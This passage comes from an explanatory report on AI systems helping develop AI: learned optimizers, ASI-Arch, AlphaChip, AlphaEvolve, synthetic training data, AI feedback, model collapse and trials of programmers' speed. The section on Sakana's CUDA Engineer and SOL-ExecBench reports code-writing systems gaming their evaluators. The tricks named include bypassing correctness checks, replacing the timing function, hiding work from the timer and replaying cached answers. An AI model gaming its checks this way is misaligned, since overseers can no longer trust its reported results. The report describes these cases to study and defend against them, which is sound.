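The constants β₁ and β₂ control how much past gradients count, and λ shrinks the parameters slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction, plus or minus, so a parameter with a huge gradient moves as far as one with a tiny gradient, apart from the shrinkage. *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023) identifies this uniform step as the main difference between Lion and other adaptive rules. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) explains that Lion also uses less memory than Adam, the usual choice, because it stores one running average for each parameter instead of two.

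Chen and colleagues reported that Lion cut the computing needed to pre-train an image classifier by up to a factor of five, and to train image generators by up to a factor of 2.3. On language models, it performed similarly to the standard learning rules or better. The paper also lists tasks where the gain was small or not statistically significant. Google has used Lion to train the model that predicts clicks on its search ads.

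It is less clear whether a rule found on small tasks will also work on the largest language models. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of such rules, treats this as an open question and recommends especially careful testing at different sizes.

### Language models as designers

A language model that writes code can propose any layer it can express as a program. EvoPrompting combined model-written code with evolutionary search in 2023, according to *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026). Woodside's list *Examples of AI Improving AI* (2023) includes an April 2023 paper that used GPT-4 to search for network layouts.

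The best-known attempt is ASI-Arch, from a group based mainly in Shanghai. The paper appeared in July 2025 as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* and is now titled *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Its subject is linear attention. In an ordinary Transformer, doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation needed for attention. Linear attention only doubles it, but usually lowers quality somewhat.

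ASI-Arch runs a loop of language-model agents, mostly OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. One agent reads notes on earlier experiments and material extracted from about 100 human-written papers, then proposes a change to DeltaNet, a human-designed network, and writes the code. Others check that the idea is new and fix the code if training crashes. Another compares the result with similar networks and writes notes for the next round. ASI-Arch chooses which designs to keep by averaging three scores: improvement in training loss, improvement on benchmarks, and a language model's rating of the design.

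The system ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million parameters. Of these, 1,350 passed the first filter, about 150 went on to a test at 340 million parameters, and 105 beat DeltaNet at that size. The project took around 20,000 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of the computing time of Zoph and Le's search, although on much newer chips. Xu and colleagues then trained five finalists at 1.3 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with Mamba2, another human design, for comparison.

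| Network | Benchmarks used in the search | New benchmarks | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| Best ASI-Arch design | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| Average of five ASI-Arch designs | 56.53 | 45.03 | 51.60 |

The main reported gain is 0.97 points over DeltaNet, nearly three times Mamba2's gain. The best design gained 1.52 points on the benchmarks that had guided the search but only 0.25 on the new ones, as would be expected if part of the gain came from fitting the designs to the search benchmarks.

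Even the larger number may be partly luck. Allen-Zhu, a researcher at Meta, warns that noise often dominates comparisons between layouts at this size, even with 100 billion tokens (pieces of text) of training. ASI-Arch, which he was not discussing, trained its finalists on 15 billion. The results table gives one score per network per benchmark, with no margin of error. An unlucky training run for DeltaNet would have made most of the 150 candidates look like improvements. Xu and colleagues repeated the search twice on a smaller budget, with similar progress each time, which tests the search but not the finalists.

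The finalists also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet on the same hardware, needed more memory, and processed input text at little more than half the speed. These are large drawbacks for a one-point gain in a method designed for efficiency.

*A Breif Look Into An Automated Architecture*, a LessWrong post that the site flagged for low quality, raises other objections that readers can check against the paper. It points out that a language model acting as judge may reward a well-written description over a good design, and that the "scaling law" for discovery claimed in the paper's original version was a straight line on a single graph. The objection about the judge is fair for the search, but the judge did not affect the scores in the table.

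Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the source of each idea in the designs. Among the 105 winners, it attributed 48.6% of ideas to the human papers, 44.8% to the system's own experiments and 6.6% to neither. Xu and colleagues consider this mix sensible in a specialised field, and human researchers probably wouldn't score very differently. The human contribution may also be easier to replace than it looks. When GPT-5.5 compiled the literature notes, a short run did slightly better than one with notes that people had prepared. The loop mattered more. With the same language model and number of attempts, ASI-Arch produced valid designs 37.4% of the time, against 8.3% for OpenEvolve, a general-purpose system.

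ASI-Arch uses language models to design parts for language models, so a good enough part could go into the next designer. For recursive self-improvement, this is the important change from 2016, when Zoph and Le's controller designed image classifiers, which could never have replaced the controller. However, nobody used ASI-Arch's finalists to run another search, and they are tiny compared with o3.

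### Work in 2026

The same group extended the method to other parts of training in *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports the same 105 layouts from the same number of experiments, so it isn't independent confirmation. For learning rules, it adds a search for better reinforcement learning methods, which train a model by rewarding good answers. The best ones beat GRPO, a widely used human-designed method, by up to 11.67 points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. That is a difference of three or four answers out of 30.

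Other experiments also compare AI designers with random search. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video, which two agents, based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran over 27 days. After 50 experiments, the agents' search had reached an average precision of 0.985, against 0.965 for random search. The agents had a real but small advantage on that task, and they were choosing from 108,000 combinations that someone had defined for them.

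Letting a model edit the training program freely has limits too. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch runs a loop in which a model edits the program and trains for five minutes per attempt. In a test reported in *Large Discovery Models* (2026), the loop lowered the error measure from 1.0069 to 0.9767 and stopped improving after about 255 attempts. The paper's own method reached 0.9342 on the same schedule. The plateau therefore came from the loop's search procedure, not the task, and a better procedure designed by people more than doubled the gain.

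### Searched structures in released models

NVIDIA has used architecture search on much larger models. Its Puzzle method starts with a finished "parent" model and looks for a more efficient version. The software prepares several alternatives for each layer, estimates how much each would hurt quality, and solves an optimization problem to pick one per layer within limits on speed and memory. With four alternatives for each of 40 layers, there would be about 10²⁴ possible models but only 160 alternatives to score. Scoring the alternatives separately relies on their effects roughly adding up.

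*Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) describes a 75-billion-parameter model made this way. Its parent model has mixture-of-experts layers, which each contain many small networks and use only a few at a time. The search determined how much to cut from each of these layers. NVIDIA's engineers left the attention layers alone and trimmed the remaining layers uniformly. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026) applies the method to gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, where software again set the sizes of parts that people had invented.

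At least one smaller component found by automated search is very common. In *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017), Prajit Ramachandran, Zoph and Le used such a search to find a better version of the simple function that each unit in a network applies to its input. The search produced one they called Swish. Meta's Llama models and many other open models use a layer based on it. However, people had already proposed the same function under another name in 2016, and Noam Shazeer designed the layer by hand.

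Outsiders cannot tell whether the most capable closed models contain anything more than this, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish very little about the structure of those models. A company that found a better structure by search would also have a good commercial reason not to publish it.

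## Published results in production: chips, kernels and training data

Since 2020, Google has reported using AI to lay out parts of its AI chips, schedule work in its data centres and speed up the training of its Gemini models. Companies also use language models to write and grade some of the training data for other language models. Most of the evidence comes from the developers, and outsiders have disputed some of it.

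### AlphaChip

A modern chip contains large blocks called macros, such as memory arrays, along with up to millions of small logic cells. Engineers have to decide where each macro goes. A poor placement makes wires longer, which slows signals and wastes power. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Google researchers described a method, later named AlphaChip, that treats placement as a game with one move per macro. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, explain how Google's public version of the software plays it:

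1. The software divides the chip's area into a grid and groups the small cells into clusters.
2. A neural network places the macros one at a time, each on the centre of a grid square.
3. A conventional program then arranges the clusters around the macros.
4. The software calculates a cost for the layout, and the network's reward is the negative of that cost.

With the weights that Cheng and colleagues used, the cost is

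wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion

Density measures how tightly the parts are packed, and congestion measures how crowded the wiring is. These two measures and wire length are all rescaled estimates. One layout of Ariane, a small open-source processor with 133 macros, scored 0.102 + ½ × 0.518 + ½ × 0.973, or about 0.848. The placement network gets no reward until it has placed every macro, much as Zoph and Le's controller got none until a network was finished.

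The *Nature* paper claimed that in under six hours the method produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*, the paper also claimed savings of thousands of hours of human effort for each generation of the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's AI chip. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, a 2024 blog post, reports that Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in every TPU generation since 2020. Google trains AlphaChip on blocks from older TPUs before using it to lay out new ones, and says it has laid out more of the chip with each generation. Google also used it for Axion, a general-purpose processor, and the chip company MediaTek built on it for its own designs.

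Critics mostly accept that Google used AlphaChip. They doubt that it beats older software, especially simulated annealing, a method from 1983. Annealing starts with some layout and makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It accepts every change that lowers the cost, and accepts a change that raises the cost by Δ with probability

e^(−Δ/*T*)

The "temperature" *T* falls as the program runs. Early on, the program accepts some bad changes, which helps it escape mediocre layouts, but by the end it accepts almost none.

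In 2022, another group at Google claimed that a well-implemented version of annealing outperformed the *Nature* method. Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, reached a similar conclusion in a 2023 conference paper. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, which sells competing software, told *Communications of the ACM* that AlphaChip was "not better than annealing" and was slower.

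Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the San Diego group's conference paper was not a test of Google's method as *Nature* described it. The group had skipped pre-training, in which the method learns from earlier chips. They also argued that the group had used too little computing power, had perhaps stopped some training runs too early, and had tested the method on outdated chip technologies.

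These objections were reasonable, and the San Diego group's updated study, which passed peer review in 2025, addresses most of them. It uses the pre-trained network that Google released in 2024, far more computing power, up to twice the suggested number of training rounds, and designs in a modern 7-nanometre technology. The table shows the results for one of its nine tests, on a processor with 220 macros in an older technology. The timing shortfall is the total time by which signals arrive late. Lower is better in every column.

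| Method | AlphaChip's cost | Wire length (metres) | Timing shortfall (nanoseconds) | Computing (CPU-hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 | 896 |
| Commercial tool from Cadence | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 | 2.6 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 322 | Under 12 hours' work |

The human layout did worst on the cost that AlphaChip tries to minimise, but best on timing. Across 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane, Cheng and colleagues found that this cost had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the final wire length, but only 0.05 with the worst timing failure. (A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the layouts in the same order.) *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that a good placement also depends on factors such as power delivery and electrical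 characteristics. AlphaChip could therefore become very good at minimising its cost without making much better chips.

Annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of the nine tests, but AlphaChip had the smaller timing shortfall in six. Human experts generally did better than AlphaChip on the two larger processors.

Cheng and colleagues could test only public designs, though. Google pre-trained AlphaChip on 20 TPU blocks, so it may do better on new TPU blocks than on unfamiliar processors. Google has published a graph in which AlphaChip's layouts have shorter wires than those by Google's engineers, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the designs are secret. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* results by another group.

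Google kept using AlphaChip for several generations of TPUs, so its layouts probably weren't bad. But the public evidence suggests that it may not have made the chips better than simulated annealing or a commercial tool would have. Software was also placing macros long before AlphaChip, so how much human work AlphaChip replaced depends on which tools Google's engineers would otherwise have used.

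### AlphaEvolve

AlphaChip does one job. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can work on any problem whose solutions a program can score. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which runs a program and returns one or more scores.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from its database and puts them, with their scores, into a prompt for a language model.
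3. The model proposes specific edits to the code. The version in the paper used two Gemini 2.0 models, a fast one for many ideas and a stronger one for better ideas.
4. The evaluator tests the new program, often on small cases first so that it can reject bad programs cheaply.
5. AlphaEvolve stores promising programs, keeping some variety among them, and repeats the process from step 2.

The main difference from earlier evolutionary programs, such as NEAT, is that the changes in step 3 come from a language model. Because the model was trained on a lot of code, its changes are more likely to be sensible than random ones. Results became much worse when Novikov and colleagues removed the evolutionary part and gave the model the same starting program every time. Using only a smaller language model also gave worse results.

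One of AlphaEvolve's results is a short formula for scheduling jobs in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't take more jobs even if its processors are half idle, so the idle part is wasted. Let *c* be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and *m* the fraction of its free memory. The scheduler now ranks machines partly by

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

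A job might take half of the free processor capacity and half of the free memory on machine A, but 80% of the free processor capacity and 20% of the free memory on machine B. Machine A scores −3 and machine B scores −5.25, so the scheduler picks A, where the job uses both resources evenly. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room, and the last two penalise imbalance.

Novikov and colleagues report that this formula recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. In a fleet of a million identical machines, that would equal 7,000 extra machines. They tested the formula in a simulator, then on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve hadn't seen, and finally in live use across the company. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) adds that the formula had been in use for over a year. This is fairly good evidence of a real gain, although only Google can check it.

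### Why a 23% gain became 1%

AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix multiplication kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. The kernel cuts the matrices into tiles, like the blocks in ATLAS, and the best tile size depends partly on the shape of the matrices. ATLAS timed many sizes on each machine, but AlphaEvolve wrote a general rule for choosing the tile size. It developed the rule on half of the matrix shapes that engineers had used, and Google tested it on the other half. With this rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the one experts had written, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

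The difference between those two figures follows from Amdahl's law. If a kernel takes up a fraction *f* of training time and becomes *s* times as fast, the fraction of training time saved is

*f* × (1 − 1/*s*)

For *s* = 1.23, the term in brackets is about 0.187, so a total saving of 1% implies that *f* is about 0.01/0.187, or 5.3%. This is only an estimate from Novikov and colleagues' two published figures, because they don't give the kernel's share of training time. If it is right, even reducing the kernel's running time to zero would have cut training time by only about 5%.

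Halving the training time would take about 69 separate savings of 1%. Each might be harder to find than the one before, since engineers would presumably start with the most promising kernels. But 1% of the cost of training a leading model is a lot of money, and the saving recurs each time Google trains a model with the kernel.

The savings in engineers' time may matter more. Novikov and colleagues write that the kernel work took days instead of "several months of dedicated engineering effort". Google DeepMind's announcement from the same week says "weeks of expert effort". Neither source describes a measured comparison, so the amount of time saved is uncertain. It is also unclear whether the estimates include the time people spent writing the evaluator.

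The paper also reports that AlphaEvolve made an implementation of attention 32% faster on graphics chips. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in an upcoming TPU, and Google's chip designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that a tool used later in the design process independently found the same simplification. The finished chip might therefore have been the same without AlphaEvolve.

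Novikov and colleagues say that Gemini, through AlphaEvolve, optimises its own training process. This is a feedback loop, because a better Gemini should make a better AlphaEvolve, which could make the next Gemini faster to train. But the measured gain from one cycle was a 1% cut in training time, and people chose the kernel, wrote the evaluator and decided to deploy the result. The change would make the resulting model more capable only if Google used the saved time for more training.

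### AlphaEvolve in 2026

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) says that AlphaEvolve is now a regular tool for designing TPUs. Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google included it in the next generation of the chip. This sounds like a bigger contribution than removing unnecessary bits, but the announcement doesn't give the saving in power or area, or say whether another tool would have found the circuit.

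AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, a task that had previously taken people months. It cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%. Both results improve Google's computers, but only a fraction of the benefit will reach AI development.

Companies outside Google have started to report results with AlphaEvolve too. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models, according to the same announcement. This gain is much larger than Gemini's 1%, probably in part because Google's engineers had already optimised Gemini's training heavily. An update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), dates AlphaEvolve's general release to July 2026. Google Cloud publishes customers' accounts, including Klarna's, but these are advertisements and are unlikely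 to include customers who got nothing from AlphaEvolve.

### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

AlphaEvolve's results depend on an evaluator that measures the right thing. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI reported results from a system whose evaluator did not. The system, called the AI CUDA Engineer, used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels for NVIDIA's graphics chips. Sakana claimed that some ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, the most common software for building neural networks.

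Users soon found that some of these kernels didn't do the calculation. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that one user spotted a flaw in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid the correctness check. Such a flaw can arise if the evaluator works out the right answer first and leaves it in memory. A kernel that does nothing may then be given the same piece of memory and appear both correct and extremely fast.

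Sakana admitted the problem in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), saying that evolutionary search with language models can "find ways to trick the verification sandbox". The search kept whichever programs scored best, including broken ones with perfect scores. Sakana later released a stricter test, according to *CompoundingKernel* (2026).

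This problem, known as reward hacking, has not gone away. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels, rejected 589 submissions from an AI agent, or 14.5% of the total. These were the most common reasons:

| Trick | How it raises the score | Kernels rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower precision | Calculates with less exact numbers, then converts the result to the required format | 259 |
| Changing the clock | Replaces the function that measures running time | 134 |
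| Hiding work | Runs calculations where the timer doesn't record them | 100 |
| Reusing answers | Saves correct results during the accuracy check and returns them during the speed test | 67 |

The benchmark caught these tricks by running checks while the code ran and having a language model read the code. A new trick might still get past both. *CUDA Agent* (2026) describes precautions for a system that trains a model to write kernels. The agent can't edit the test files, call the standard PyTorch functions or search the web, and each kernel must give correct answers on five random inputs.

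Google's results look safer because engineers set up the problems to limit the damage a flawed score could do, which was a large part of the work. The scheduling formula only ranks machines another program has already found suitable, so a bad formula would waste capacity but couldn't assign a job to a machine without room for it. The rule for tile sizes doesn't change the kernel's mathematics. AlphaEvolve could have broken the attention code while making it faster, but human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

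### Models that write training data

AI also produces training data for new AI systems. By October 2023, Woodside's list of examples of AI improving AI had 39 entries, including a DeepMind robot-control system that repeatedly generated training data for its own next version. But most work of this kind involves text.

Self-Instruct, which Yizhong Wang and colleagues introduced in December 2022, started with 175 tasks written by people. The program gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, eight tasks at a time and prompted it to write new ones. It discarded tasks that were too similar to those it already had and used the same model to write answers, producing about 52,000 instructions. Wang and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on the results. Its score on a standard set of unfamiliar tasks rose by 33 percentage points, nearly matching a version that OpenAI had trained with human-written examples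 and private user data.

When an expert checked 200 examples from the data, only 54% were valid in every respect. Training on the data still helped, probably because GPT-3 already had much of the knowledge it needed and was mainly learning to follow instructions. This would also explain how a model could improve by learning from its own output.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used a stronger model to teach weaker ones, a technique called distillation. It had trained its R1 model to reason through problems, partly by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, including roughly 600,000 worked solutions to reasoning problems. For these, it generated several solutions to each problem and kept only the correct ones. It then trained smaller open models from Alibaba and Meta to imitate the examples.

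One of these smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. The same starting model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it by rewarding its own correct answers. Learning from a better model was therefore much more effective for the small model than trial and error, at least with the amount of training DeepSeek tried.

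But distillation needs a better model to learn from, so it's more useful for catching up than for moving ahead. Student models do sometimes outperform their teachers in narrow areas. Microsoft's phi-4, from December 2024, was trained on a mix in which 40% of the text was synthetic, much of it generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. It scored higher than GPT-4o on tests of mathematics and graduate-level science. Microsoft's researchers had designed the data to concentrate on reasoning, presumably more than GPT-4o's training data did.

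### Models that grade answers

Companies often train chatbots by having people choose the better of two answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Hiring people to make these choices is slow and expensive.

In December 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described Constitutional AI, a method that replaces some human comparisons of answers with AI comparisons. People write a list of principles, the "constitution". In the first stage, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer according to one of the principles, and rewrites it. Training on the rewritten answers makes the model less harmful. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices train the reward model. Anthropic still used human comparisons for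 helpfulness, but only AI comparisons for harmlessness.

Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI and human feedback in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained otherwise similar models with each kind, then asked people to judge the results. For text summaries, people preferred the model trained on AI feedback to a baseline trained without either kind 71% of the time, and the model trained on human feedback to the same baseline 73% of the time. When people compared the two models with each other, they preferred each equally often. In a test of harmlessness, people rated 88% of answers harmless after AI feedback and 76% after human feedback.

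Lee and colleagues estimated that AI feedback cost less than a tenth as much as human feedback. To reduce the AI's bias towards whichever answer it saw first, they showed it each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results. In one experiment, training still helped when the model giving feedback was the same size as the model being trained, so the model giving feedback didn't have to be much more capable.

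These results are encouraging for short summaries and ordinary conversations, which people can judge quickly. They are weaker evidence about long proofs or large programs, where a persuasive answer may contain an error that neither a person nor an AI notices. For these tasks, developers prefer automatic checks where possible, such as running the program.

In Constitutional AI, people still choose the principles, and a short list can influence millions of comparisons. Each comparison therefore takes much less human work, and the few decisions people still make matter more.

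### Model collapse

If models increasingly learn from other models' output, errors might build up from one generation to the next. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and so on. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

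A simple example shows why. Take *n* numbers from a bell curve with variance σ², fit a new bell curve to them by the standard maximum-likelihood method, take *n* numbers from the new curve, and repeat. After *k* rounds, the expected variance is

(1 − 1/*n*)ᵏ × σ²

With 100 numbers per round, only about 37% of the original variance remains after 100 rounds. Rare values disappear first, because a small sample often misses them and later rounds can't recover them. In language, rare values might be unusual facts or ways of writing.

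The collapse depends heavily on the assumption that each generation replaces the old data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in each round, quality fell only slightly. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues went further in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), adding each new batch of synthetic data to all the earlier data, including the real data. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data made the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulated instead, the error after *k* generations was

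*E* × (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/*k*²)

where *E* is the error after the first generation. This never exceeds about 1.64 × *E*, however many generations there are. Experiments with small language models and image generators also showed no collapse when data accumulated.

Accumulating data may prevent collapse without making each model better than the last. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues argue in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that even a small share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. But their result comes mainly from a simplified mathematical model and concerns data not selected for quality.

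Developers select their training data. DeepSeek, for example, checked for correct answers, which added information missing from R1's unfiltered output about which solutions were right. A reliable way to choose good examples is therefore probably more important for recursive self-improvement than the proportion of synthetic data. Such checks exist for much of mathematics and programming, but rarely for judgments such as which research project to pursue.

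Companies evidently think synthetic data is useful. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists synthetic data as a training source and both human and AI feedback as training methods, but doesn't give the proportions. The Chinese company Moonshot AI was more specific in its 2025 report on Kimi K2. In one test, a model that read the same text ten times answered 23.8% of factual questions correctly. A model that read ten AI-written rephrasings once each, with different wording but the same facts, answered 28.9% correctly.

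### Missing failures and independent checks

Developers rarely report how often a method failed. Novikov and colleagues give a rough success rate for mathematics, where AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result in about 20% of more than 50 problems and matched it in about 75%. They also describe four successful projects on Google's own infrastructure, but not how many others people tried and abandoned. Four successes in five attempts would make AlphaEvolve a very reliable tool for engineers. It would still be valuable if there were 200 attempts, but people would have to spend much more time on ones that failed.

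They also tend to leave out the human effort behind a success. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. They often learned what they needed to specify only after seeing early results. A claim that AlphaEvolve solved a problem in two days may therefore describe only the final run.

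Outsiders can check some of these methods. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, matched or beat its published results on five of nine test problems, which suggests that the method doesn't rely on Google secrets. But outsiders can't repeat the measurements behind the reported savings of 0.7% of Google's data-centre capacity and 1% of Gemini's training time, because they would need Google's computers and code.

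## Trials, field studies and staff estimates of programmers' speed

Several groups of researchers have compared how programmers work with and without AI, and their results differ widely. Programmers with AI finished in less than half the time in one trial but took 19% longer in another. Research staff at Anthropic think they get about four times as much done with AI.

### The Copilot trial of 2022

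GitHub Copilot began as an autocomplete tool that suggested the next lines of code as a programmer typed. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues tested it shortly before its general release in 2022 for their paper *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). They hired 95 freelance programmers, gave Copilot to 45 of them chosen at random, and asked everyone to write a simple web server as fast as possible. The server only had to read a request as text and return the right reply, without handling real network traffic. Programmers were timed until their code passed 12 tests, and faster ones earned more.

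Programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and those without it took 161. That is a 55.8% cut in time (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%), or 2.3 times the speed. The averages cover only the 35 people in each group who finished.

The task suited the tool well because it was small and self-contained, the programmers could see the tests, and the models behind such tools were probably trained on many similar programs. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. The trial is good evidence that even an early tool could speed up routine work, but we can't infer much from it about work on a large existing program.

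The participants didn't exaggerate the benefit. On average they guessed that Copilot made them 35% more productive, well below the measured gain.

### METR's trial of 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, used nearly the opposite conditions. METR recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their own projects for five years on average.

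Each developer listed jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random 50/50 draw then decided whether the developer could use AI on that job. Because the developers defined the jobs before the draw, they couldn't make AI look better by splitting one job into three. Each developer did some jobs with AI and some without, so differences in skill between people had little effect. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

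Becker and colleagues measured the effect as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Across 246 jobs, *S* was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the jobs that allowed AI happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning researchers 38%. The developers' forecasts of how long each job would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long jobs from short ones even though they misjudged AI's effect.

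In screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks that a developer knew well, where the AI had the least to offer and lacked a lot of unwritten knowledge about the project. Some developers said that using AI took less effort, which might explain why slower work felt faster, but Becker and colleagues consider the evidence on this unclear.

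The sample was only sixteen people, who reported their own times. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but the slowdown was similar among those who had. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

### The follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

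METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said that working without AI was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber.

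For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take five hours without AI. AI cuts two of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the other eight, so it saves 8 hours out of 50, or 16%. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

The study had other problems. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, and then found it hard to say how long either had taken.

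METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Developers' refusals to do paid work without AI are also evidence of a speedup, since they suggest that developers find AI useful. But developers may value AI because it makes work easier, not faster. Those in the first trial tended to keep using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down.

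### A company that tried to double its output

Field studies avoid the refusal problem by observing people at their normal work, but they lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their productivity within a year by using AI. The measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer, where a merged pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submitted for review and that was then added to the program.

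The researchers had records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and set this against the change among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same month. Their preferred model is roughly

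log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + level for that month + 0.11 × (uses AI) + 0.025 × log(1 + AI-written lines so far)

Starting to use AI raises output by about 12%. After that, each doubling of a developer's accumulated AI-written lines goes with about 1.7% more pull requests. At the level of use in April 2026, the two effects together amount to 1.46 times as many pull requests. He and colleagues use 1.46, rather than 2.09, as their main estimate.

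Even 1.46 is uncertain. Productive developers accumulate AI-written code faster, so part of the second term may reflect the effect of productivity on AI use. Two stricter methods compare each adopter only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI. They give average gains after adoption of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods wrongly treat much of the rapid growth in early 2026 as a general trend.

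The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number that added features or fixed bugs rose faster than the total. So developers probably didn't just split their work into smaller pieces to raise the number of pull requests, which was the official target. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. It is harder to know whether the extra work was worth doing. For example, the researchers couldn't tell whether the additional bug fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code.

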